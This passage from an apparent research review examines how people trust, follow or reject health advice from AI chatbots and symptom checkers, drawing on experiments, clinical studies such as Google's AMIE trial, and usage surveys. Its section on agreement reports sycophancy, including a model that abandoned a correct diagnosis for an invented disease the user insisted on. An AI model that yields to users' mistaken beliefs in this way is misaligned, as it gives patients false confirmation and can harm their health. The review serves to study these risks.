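A larger American experiment, reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), also found that people trust a human source more than an AI. In July 2025, the researchers told 1,502 adults that advice came from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. Describing the AI as a specialist made no significant difference.

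Whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. In one scenario, a person with chest discomfort was told either to seek emergency care at once or, because a heart attack was unlikely in the circumstances, to treat acid reflux. Participants rated the reflux advice 0.48 points less credible. They rated accurate but surprising diet advice about cholesterol only 0.20 points less credible than the advice they expected.

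Landrum and colleagues wrote the reflux advice to be accurate, so rejecting it counts as under-reliance, but doubting reassurance about chest pain is a fairly safe mistake. The rejection also suggests that people do not accept reassurance about every symptom. They might accept it more readily for tiredness or bloating, which many people already expect to be harmless, but the experiment did not test such a symptom.

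People who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people with these attitudes are more likely to delay or avoid seeing a doctor. If the pattern also holds outside experiments, some of the people who most need encouragement to see a doctor may be especially open to advice from a health chatbot.

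### Why both findings can be true

Shekar's participants liked AI answers when they did not know the source, and Reis's participants rated identical text lower when they thought an AI had helped to write it. These results are compatible, because a person can find a text convincing and still distrust its author. Consistent with Reis's finding, people in Shekar's third experiment, which did name a source, trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them.

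People who open ChatGPT know that it is an AI, so the labelled condition is closer to ordinary use in that respect. But they have chosen to ask an AI, whereas the experiments assigned the source at random. People who distrust AI are probably less common among those who ask chatbots about their symptoms than among the experiments' participants, so the average penalty for an AI label may overstate how wary actual users are.

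Ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the fictitious service said to have given the advice. About 19% saved it when the advice was attributed to a doctor and 18.5% when it was attributed to AI, a difference easily explained by chance. People who rate AI advice slightly lower may be just as ready to use it, especially if the service is free and answers immediately.

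Whether people follow advice also depends on the decision they face. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 384 of 494 participants (78%) followed a decision aid's advice. The paper contrasts this with a study of actual users, in which only a minority of people told by a symptom checker to visit an emergency department went. The paper suggests that people may rely on a tool more when deciding whether they need professional care at all than when choosing between emergency and ordinary care. If so, they rely on it most for the decision in which false reassurance can keep them at home.

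Following a tool less often can mean missing good advice. In the German trial by Kopka and colleagues, people chose better after seeing Ada's advice, but they were right 64.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for Ada on the same cases in an earlier test. If Ada was equally accurate in the trial, participants achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain and presumably missed the rest mostly by sticking to wrong first choices.

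Participants in Shekar's and Reis's experiments judged single replies to other people's questions. A conversation about one's own symptoms may create more trust. In interviews, Kopka and colleagues found that people relied on a tool more when its advice seemed personal, and trusted it more when using it felt like a social interaction. A chatbot that remembers the user's age, job and knee problem can make its advice seem personal without being any more accurate.

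### Explanations, sources and signs of doubt

If people cannot judge medical advice directly, designers can try to give them clues about its quality. The most natural clue is an explanation, which chatbots supply without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources with 308 Americans. Participants answered difficult general-knowledge questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time.

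*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested ways of showing a model's uncertainty on hard medical questions. The 192 participants had degrees and experience with LLMs but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, which got four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on the more uncertain words.

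The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. The last column is the calibration score, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-knowledge questions** | | | |
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
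| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| **Medical questions** | | | |
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | +31.0 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | +21.5 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | +30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | +31.3 |

The two halves of the table are not comparable. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's false answers often sounded more plausible than its true ones, which is why the first score is negative. The medical questions were not chosen this way, and participants answering them could search the web.

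Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also made participants more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Many of those who disagreed with Theta said that a source had contradicted it. The sources were real and relevant, but a chatbot could gain the same credibility by citing a page that does not support its claim.

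Whether explanations do harm depends partly on how often the chatbot is right. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered correctly 58% of the time with the answer alone, 66% with an explanation and 65% with sources, because trusting the chatbot more improves accuracy when most of its advice is right. But with explanations they would still have accepted 83% of the wrong answers, compared with 68% with sources. In medicine, accepting those wrong answers may matter more than the overall score.

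Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Spotting Theta's mistake takes only simple arithmetic, but a patient would need medical knowledge to see that a chatbot's description of a symptom does not fit its diagnosis.

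In the medical experiment, none of the displays of uncertainty significantly improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often overall, perhaps because they found the unshaded words reassuring. The single score and the step-by-step scores made people less confident in their own answers. The calibration score fell when people saw the single score, but the drop was not statistically significant.

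Participants who saw the step-by-step scores also checked less, clicking on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information. But they checked more selectively, searching the web for about a third of the AI's wrong answers and about 15% of its right ones. Accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were hard and because models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, in which case the display doesn't flag the error.

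How a chatbot words its doubt also affects how much people rely on its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Few chatbots write this way unless asked, and one that began every answer with the phrase would lower trust in right answers as well as wrong ones.

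General information about the risks of chatbots seems to lower people's trust in them. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants cards that explained the risks of LLMs, while the others saw only a short disclaimer. The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but overall people became no more confident about when to rely on one. Those who knew more about AI did gain confidence. The experiment did not test whether anyone's judgement improved, since participants never had to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

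### When the chatbot agrees with the user

Many users already have a theory about what is wrong when they consult a chatbot. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react when an AI confirms or contradicts their theory. Eighty-one people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, each read eight short cases and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice, and chose again. The researchers decided in advance whether the AI would agree, so its agreement was not evidence that the participant was right.

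Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. But an unbiased person would also change their mind more often after being contradicted, because agreement gives them no reason to. Better evidence of bias is that agreement increased people's confidence while contradiction hardly changed it. Even this is uncertain, because people who switched to the AI's diagnosis may have been as confident in it as they were in their original one.

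No diagnosis counted as correct in this experiment, so it cannot provide a calibration score. It does show how following wrong advice and rejecting right advice could arise from the same habit. If a user starts with the right diagnosis and the chatbot is wrong, the user may well abandon it. If the user is wrong and the chatbot is right, the user will keep the mistake about half the time. If both make the same mistake, the user will almost certainly keep it and feel surer of it, which the researchers call false confirmation. A human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, made no detectable difference compared with a flat, mechanical one.

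The more often a chatbot agrees with wrong theories, the less its agreement should raise a user's confidence. Suppose a user's theory has an even chance of being right, and the chatbot agrees with 90% of right theories and 20% of wrong ones. Its agreement should then raise the user's confidence from 50% to 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1). If it agrees with 60% of wrong theories instead, an identical reply should raise confidence only to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

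Some models adopt a user's mistaken belief. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested how nine models diagnosed a simulated patient who described the symptoms and then, in some versions, repeated a mistaken belief over three turns. In one example, Gemma-3-27B first gave the correct diagnosis but within one turn replaced it with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. A user who saw only the final answer would take it as independent support for their own idea.

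Agreement can also make people trust the chatbot itself more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which was not about health, participants rated a model that took their side as more capable and more honest. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a chatbot that adapted its position to the user's gained trust when its tone was neutral but lost trust when it also complimented the user. People seem to notice flattery more easily than agreement alone, and medical replies usually have the neutral tone that makes agreement persuasive. Neither experiment tested whether people could tell good advice from bad.

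### Why experience is a poor teacher

People might learn when to trust a chatbot through repeated use, although symptom advice is hard to learn from. The experiments described here cannot show whether this happens, because most of them tested people in one short session.

People follow wrong advice and reject right advice partly because chatbots answer inconsistently, so a user's own experience may not reveal the error rate. If a chatbot always mishandled questions about asthma, one bad experience could teach a user to avoid it for asthma. But if it gets the same question wrong one time in five, about a third of users who ask it five times will get only right answers (0.8⁵ = 0.33) and could reasonably conclude that it is reliable. Someone who gets a wrong answer the first time might give up on a tool that is usually right.

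Most people also ask too few serious questions to learn how accurate a chatbot is. Over ten questions, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, and one that is right 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting eight or more right. Ten questions are therefore too few to distinguish the two with much confidence, even if the user learned the true answer every time and the company never updated the model.

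Asking a chatbot the same question again helps less than it seems to. A changed answer is a useful warning, and one participant in the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues trusted ChatGPT less after noticing that it answered simple questions inconsistently. But getting the same answer again is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can be consistently wrong. GPT-5.2 was wrong every time in about a quarter of the nurse-line cases used by Janiszewski and colleagues, so a user with one of those cases could grow more certain of a mistake by asking repeatedly.

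It is better to check a chatbot's answer elsewhere, but people often don't do this independently of the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot. Those who trusted it most tended to check its answers by asking it again. Even people with little trust in it started their search from its first answer. For example, someone told that their headaches are due to tension may search for "tension headache" and find a page that matches their symptoms.

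The biggest obstacle is that users seldom find out when reassurance was wrong. Someone the chatbot sends to a doctor usually gets some kind of answer, but someone who stays at home gets one only if the illness becomes obvious, and most minor complaints clear up whatever the advice was. If a serious disease emerges months later, the patient may think it is new or may not remember what the chatbot said. With a slow condition such as coeliac disease, it could take years for the patient to learn that the advice was wrong.

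In the earlier example of 1,000 users, almost everyone the tool reassured would have turned out to be fine, while most of those it alarmed would have worried for nothing. Users would learn to trust its reassurance and doubt its alarms. This fits the odds, but a user who got an alarm was still about four times as likely to be seriously ill as the average user, and someone who has made three needless trips to the doctor may ignore the fourth warning.

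## Studies of real patients with clinicians watching

In a clinic, researchers can compare a chatbot's suggestions with the final diagnosis by reading the patient's records weeks later, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home may never learn whether the answer was right. The patients also have real symptoms and a stake in the answer, unlike the Oxford volunteers. The drawback is that these patients have a clinician who watches the conversation or sees them soon afterwards, and most people who consult a chatbot don't.

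### A chatbot before the appointment

In October 2026, The Lancet published a study in which 98 patients at a Boston primary care practice talked to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had given a detailed account in a March preprint. (Brodeur also led the study of 76 emergency-department cases in Science.)

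AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. The software around the model makes it a medical tool by leading the patient through five stages, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do. AMIE asks about the main complaint, takes a history, and then asks further questions to narrow down the possible conditions. It summarises what it has understood and invites corrections. It then presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician, and answers questions until the patient ends the chat.

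The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. They offered each participant $25, later raised to $50. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the patients invited, 140 agreed by phone, 114 started a conversation, 100 finished it and 98 then attended their appointment. Two conversations didn't count because one patient's real concern was pregnancy and the other's was mental health, although their records gave other reasons for the visit.

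A doctor watched every conversation live while the patient shared their screen on a video call. The doctor had to step in if the patient seemed likely to hurt themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the chatbot, asked to stop, or was at risk of clinical harm from the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

No doctor had to stop a conversation for safety, but Brodeur and colleagues describe three in which the doctor added or corrected something. One doctor asked about further symptoms and ruled out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. The Lancet version has a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one conversation with a hallucination (a made-up statement)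 and five in which clinical information had to be added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the total as up to six. For home use, these conversations (up to 6%) are more informative than the absence of safety stops, because a person alone would not have had the correction or the extra advice.

### How often AMIE listed the right diagnosis

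Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors settled on a final diagnosis from the patient's records without seeing AMIE's suggestions. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), in its top three in 73 (74%) and in its top seven in 88 (90%). Suggestions that were very close but not exact counted as matches.

Tests confirmed only 46 of the final diagnoses. The other 52 depended on clinical judgement, which AMIE may have influenced, because many of the clinicians had read its list before they saw the patient. If AMIE suggested a strained muscle, the clinician agreed, and the pain went away, the diagnosis would count as a match even if the cause was something else. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 diagnoses than for the 46 confirmed by tests. Its influence on clinicians could explain this, but those cases may also have been easier, and the difference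 was small enough to be due to chance.

Other doctors compared AMIE's lists and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had more information, since they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. Neither patients nor clinicians ever saw AMIE's full plans, so the safety rating can't show what patients would have done if they had relied on those plans.

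AMIE's internal confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not its list was right. Further questions improved its suggestions only when it ended up with the right diagnosis, and in those conversations its suggestions had usually been better from the first exchange. This resembles the dependence on the main complaint that Srirag and colleagues found in simulated conversations. A long, thorough interview therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot has corrected poor early suggestions.

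### What changed at the appointment

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. For the other 44, they said this material helped them prepare in 33 (75%) and probably or definitely changed what they did in 25 (57%). In interviews, clinicians said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking what the patient had already told AMIE.

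One clinician rated a conversation "somewhat harmful". According to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, which made the patient anxious. Mentioning cancer may still have been correct. Listing unlikely but dangerous conditions will frighten some people who are well, but it can prevent false reassurance.

The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is the most hopeful reading of the results. Schaekermann was one of the study's leaders, and Google's parent company paid for it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that these visits went better than they would have without AMIE. The clinicians interviewed were the ten who had seen the most participants. Brodeur and colleagues do cite some supporting evidence from earlier research, in which an LLM that took histories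 before specialist appointments made the consultations more efficient.

Patients' attitudes to AI in general became more positive after one conversation with AMIE and stayed that way after the appointment. Yet fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. The more positive attitudes could make over-reliance more likely if patients extend them to unsupervised chatbots.

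### Symptom checkers in emergency departments and clinics

Larger studies have tested symptom checkers, which are easier to study because their questions are fixed. For *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,543 patients at a Swiss hospital. Patients answered questions from the symptom checker SMASS pathfinder on a tablet before hospital staff treated them as usual.

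Doctors then checked the tool's advice in three rounds. In the first, one doctor read the tool's report of each patient's symptoms and judged the advice not urgent enough in 210 cases (8.3%). Two more doctors agreed in 50 of those. Five others then read the hospital's discharge reports for these 50 and judged whether following the advice would have put the patient at risk. They never all agreed that it would, but a majority thought so in four cases.

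That is a low rate, but the method could miss some dangerous errors. Doctors in the first round saw only what the tool had recorded. If a breathless man did not mention his swollen calf, the tool might class his case as non-urgent and the doctor might agree, so the case would never reach the doctors who had the discharge reports. The tool also gave cautious advice, telling 68% of patients to get care immediately. The study's first author founded and runs the company that makes the tool, although independent researchers ran the trial and analysed the data.

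Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues (2024) reported much more worrying results in *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*. In 2021, patients at a German university hospital used both tools in random order, and the team analysed data from 437 of them. Doctors compared each tool's suggestions with the diagnosis at discharge.

| Share of 437 patients | Ada | Symptoma |
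|---|---|---|
| Discharge diagnosis ranked first | 14% | 4% |
| Discharge diagnosis in the top five | 27% | 13% |
| Same or a plausible diagnosis in the top five | 75% | 64% |
| Potentially life-threatening diagnosis missed | 13% | 14% |

A missed diagnosis does not always lead to dangerous advice, but Ada's triage was also poor. It matched the doctors' judgement in 34% of cases, was too cautious in 53% and was not urgent enough in 13%. Of the 117 patients who needed emergency care, 31 (26%) got less urgent advice.

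Ada was also wrong for all 15 patients who could have looked after themselves, although in the trial by Kopka and colleagues its advice had helped people recognise such cases from written descriptions. Fifteen patients are too few to overturn that result, and people who go to hospital when they could have stayed at home are unlikely to be typical of those who can look after themselves. Still, Ada's success with written cases did not guarantee good advice for these patients.

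The probabilities the tools gave were little help in telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Ada gave an average probability of 51% when its first suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong. Symptoma gave slightly higher probabilities when it was wrong (79%) than when it was right (75%). Participants in Kopka and colleagues' interviews liked such numbers, which could mislead them if the numbers aren't higher for correct suggestions.

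Results also depend on where researchers find their patients. In a Canadian study, *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, a prototype gave accurate advice 73% of the time and potentially harmful advice in 2–3% of encounters. It needlessly recommended hospital to 27% of people who had come to an emergency department, but to only 7% of those who had gone to primary care. The paper suggests that people at the hospital reported more severe symptoms. It also compares the prototype with telephone triage by nurses and doctors, which has a median accuracy of 75% and a rate of harm from under-triage of 1.3–3.2%.

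### General-purpose chatbots

None of these studies tested a general-purpose chatbot as the public uses it. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* is one that came closer. In 2024, it had 292 urology patients ask a chatbot running on GPT-4, now an old model, about their own condition. Most found the answers useful, complete and easy to understand, and 53% thought LLMs answered questions better than search engines. They rated urologists higher for giving understandable answers. These ratings are patients' opinions and don't show that the chatbot was accurate or safe.

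### What 98 conversations can say about rare harms

Suppose that none of the 98 Boston patients came to serious harm. That would be reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones. If the true risk in each conversation is p, the chance that all 98 pass without harm is (1 − p)⁹⁸. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives nearly the same answer. A risk of 3% would mean 30,000 harmed users in every million. Nothing suggests the real risk is that high, but a study of this size can't rule it out.

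| True rate of serious harm | Chance of seeing none in 98 conversations | Harm-free conversations needed to rule out a rate this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.7% | about 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 30,000 |

Meer and colleagues wanted their study to be large enough to show that dangerous under-triage occurred in fewer than 1% of cases. They calculated that they would need at least 2,185 patients if the true rate was 0.5%. They found four cases of dangerous under-triage among 2,543 patients, which gave an upper limit of 0.36% for the rate. If AMIE had made dangerous mistakes at the same rate as the Swiss tool, a study of 98 people would have had an 86% chance of finding none.

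The limit is much weaker for seriously ill patients, the only ones a chatbot can falsely reassure about a serious disease. If 2% of the Boston patients had been seriously ill, as in the earlier example of 1,000 users, that would be about two people. Even if AMIE had handled both correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate among the seriously ill would be 78%.

### Why success in a clinic does not carry over to home use

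The Boston patients had already decided to see a clinician and had an appointment within five days, so the study could not test whether a chatbot keeps people away from care. Someone at home without an appointment would have to decide to book one, possibly after reading that the problem is probably minor. If AMIE had wrongly reassured one of the Boston patients, the clinician would probably have had a chance to correct the mistake before the delay did much harm. Two of the 100 patients who finished a conversation missed their appointments, one because she was outside Massachusetts and could not legally have a video visit, and the other because the symptoms had gone. Both saw a clinician later and came to no harm.

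Triage staff had also removed the patients for whom bad advice would be most dangerous. AMIE never had to send a real patient to an emergency department in this study, so its ability to do so remains untested outside simulations. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, who may well ask chatbots for help.

People may behave differently when they know a doctor is watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online, and such challenges can make a chatbot's answers less safe. Participants may also have answered AMIE's questions more carefully than they would late at night on a phone. Some services include supervision by a doctor, so evidence from them applies to the chatbot and the doctor together. Brodeur and colleagues describe one such service, Mo, a chatbot from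 the company Alan, whose replies a doctor must rate within 15 minutes.

The emergency-department studies included only people who had already gone to hospital, so they left out people with the same chest pain who stayed at home. The Swiss and German teams also hid the tools' advice from patients, which kept them safe but meant that nobody could follow it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that did look at what patients intended to do and what care they then got. Patients became less uncertain and used care more appropriately after consulting an AI symptom checker. Such changes are hard to attribute to the tool without a comparison group, because symptoms often improve or worsen in the meantime.

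The Boston researchers write that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", Hits Radio reports. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told the station that the NHS would need larger, independent studies comparing such tools with current care and measuring whether patients do better.

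## Surveys, diaries and usage records: who asks, and whether they see a doctor later or sooner

KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, and 32% said they had used an AI tool or chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. Unlike the patients in the Boston study, few of them will have had a clinician watching, so researchers can learn what they did next only by asking them, reading their diaries or analysing records of their chats and care.

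### How many people ask

Other polls have produced figures from 22% to 34%, partly because they asked different questions and partly because use was growing. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, based on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In October 2025, 22% told Pew that they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*.

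*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, gives a figure of 25% from a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. The best source for Britain is King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), based on a survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026.

| Survey | What people said they had done | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, US | Used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or health conditions | 27% |
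| KFF, US | Used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care | 16% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, US | Ever use chatbots to find out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, US | Ever use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |
| King's College London, UK | Used a chatbot for health advice as well as contacting a GP or the NHS | 25% |
| King's College London, UK | Used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or the NHS | 15% |

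The two American figures for deciding whether to see a doctor are close, although the questions differed. A figure can still double depending on whether it is a share of chatbot users or of all adults. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of chatbot users have asked one what is causing their symptoms, which is the same finding as the 25% of all adults in the table. A later Pew report, from October 2026, covers attitudes. According to Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, about 78% of Americans were open to AI explaining medical information to patients, while 51% worried about the privacy of their data.

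In a second poll, in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

Company records give much larger numbers. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. This includes questions about insurance and bills, so fewer people ask about symptoms. OpenAI also states that three in five American adults used AI for their health in the past three months, nearly twice KFF's figure for a whole year. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, which would explain the difference.

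Users tend to be young and well off. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 48% for people with high incomes and 28% for those with low incomes. Uninsured adults were also more likely than insured adults to have used AI for health (40% against 31%), according to KFF data cited by Texas 2036, a policy group. That gap comes from mental health, where 30% of uninsured and 14% of insured adults had asked for advice. KFF found no difference by insurance for physical health.

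### Why people ask

Among KFF's users, the most common major reason for asking was wanting quick information or support (65%), while 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. KFF's summary shortens the second reason to looking up information before seeing a provider, which would also fit someone who had already booked an appointment. In the British survey, where people picked their top three reasons, 46% chose convenience, 45% curiosity, and 39% uncertainty about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP. A quarter said they were waiting too long for NHS services.

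Cost matters more in the United States, and mostly to particular groups. About 19% of the users KFF surveyed said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for turning to AI, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them.

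Seeing a doctor also takes time. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for.

Many people ask when clinics are closed. *AXA research shows AI is driving people to delay care*, a press release from the British health insurer AXA Health, reports that 93% of AI users say they have checked symptoms late at night. OpenAI reports that seven in ten American health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But if clinics open only on weekdays, those hours cover 45 of the roughly 112 waking hours in a week, so about 60% of conversations would fall outside them even if people asked at a steady rate while awake.

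OpenAI also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to about 555,000, so one of the two periods is probably wrong.

### When the alternative is no care

These reasons affect what a chatbot should be compared with. A man with a three-week cough, no insurance and no regular doctor may be choosing between a chatbot and nothing. If he wasn't going to see a doctor anyway, the chatbot can't delay his appointment, though poor advice could still harm him.

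Suppose a chatbot persuades one in ten people who would have seen a doctor not to go, and one in five people who would not have gone to make a visit. Of 100 people with easy access to a doctor, perhaps 80 would have gone without the chatbot. It removes 8 of those visits and adds 4, leaving 76. Of 100 people with poor access, perhaps 30 would have gone. The chatbot removes 3 visits and adds 14, bringing the total to 41. The same chatbot reduces visits in the first group and increases them in the second. The real increase would probably be smaller, since some people advised to see a doctor could not afford the appointment.

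GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) summarises a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, which argues that reliance on chatbots reflects failing access to care more than a preference for the technology. The surveys support this argument for young and poorer users. It fits most users less well, because speed and curiosity are more common reasons than cost, and people with high incomes use chatbots the most.

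### People who do not follow up

In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health.

Young adults were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked without following up, so about 58% of those who asked (21 ÷ 36) did not see anyone afterwards, compared with about 42% across all ages. KFF's report breaks these figures down by age but not by income or insurance. Young adults are more likely to be poor and uninsured, so money could explain the difference, but they may also have had less serious complaints.

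Someone who didn't follow up may have made the right decision. KFF did not ask whether the problem needed a doctor, whether it went away, or whether the person was already planning to see one when they asked the AI. The 58% who followed up could include people who already had an appointment.

### Later, sooner, or both

Two surveys from 2026 seem to show opposite effects on when people seek care. According to an AXA Health release, which Simons (2026) reported on 14 April, 59% of people who check symptoms with AI have delayed speaking to a professional because the tool reassured them. In a November press release, Oshi Health, an American company that treats digestive conditions, announced that 69% of AI users with digestive concerns had moved an appointment earlier or booked one they otherwise wouldn't have (Winfield Courier, 2026).

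| Survey | Who answered | Later, or not at all | Sooner, or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Health | About 1,000 AI users in the UK | 59% delayed speaking to a professional because AI reassured them | 59% sought help they later found they didn't need because AI worried them |
| King's College London | 866 UK adults who had used a chatbot for health | 21% had decided against professional advice because of something a chatbot said | 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice |
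| Raynes and Maese | US adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | 14% skipped a visit in that time because of the AI's advice | 22% said AI had helped them identify problems earlier |
| Oshi Health, in the Winfield Courier | 285 Americans who use AI for digestive concerns | – | 65% booked an appointment because of something they learned; 69% moved one earlier or booked an extra one |

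At least 18% of AXA's users must have delayed care on one occasion and sought it needlessly on another, since 59% and 59% add up to 118%. AXA treats an extra appointment as a problem if the patient later decides it was unnecessary, whereas Oshi presents extra appointments as a benefit and doesn't say how many turned out to be needed. Both sponsors have a commercial interest in their conclusions. AXA's release also promotes access to health professionals who can check an AI's answers, and Oshi sells the kind of care its respondents were booking.

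The AXA and King's College London surveys came out within weeks of each other in the same country, yet one found 59% and the other 21%. Part of the gap must come from the questions, because a person who waits two days before ringing the GP has delayed but has not decided against going. AXA's release does not give the exact wording of its question. It calls the delayed care "essential", but people's answers about their own behaviour can't establish that.

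The AXA and King's College London figures count people who have ever had a given experience, so they rise with chatbot use. If each conversation had only a 5% chance of causing a delay, 60% of people who had held 18 conversations would have delayed at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁸). AXA's 59% could therefore occur even if chatbots rarely cause delays. Gallup's 14% is easier to interpret because it covers a single month.

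Raynes and Maese's headline estimate for Gallup, that 14 million American adults skipped a visit, is harder to accept. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, reports that just over 66 million have ever used AI for healthcare advice, and 14% of that is about 9 million. For 14% to equal 14 million, about 100 million people would need to have asked AI in the past month.

AXA included people who don't use AI. Of these, 23% had delayed care after reassurance from digital sources and 27% had sought unnecessary care, less than half the rates among AI users. But the two groups may not look up symptoms equally often, and people who rarely check online have few chances to be reassured by what they find.

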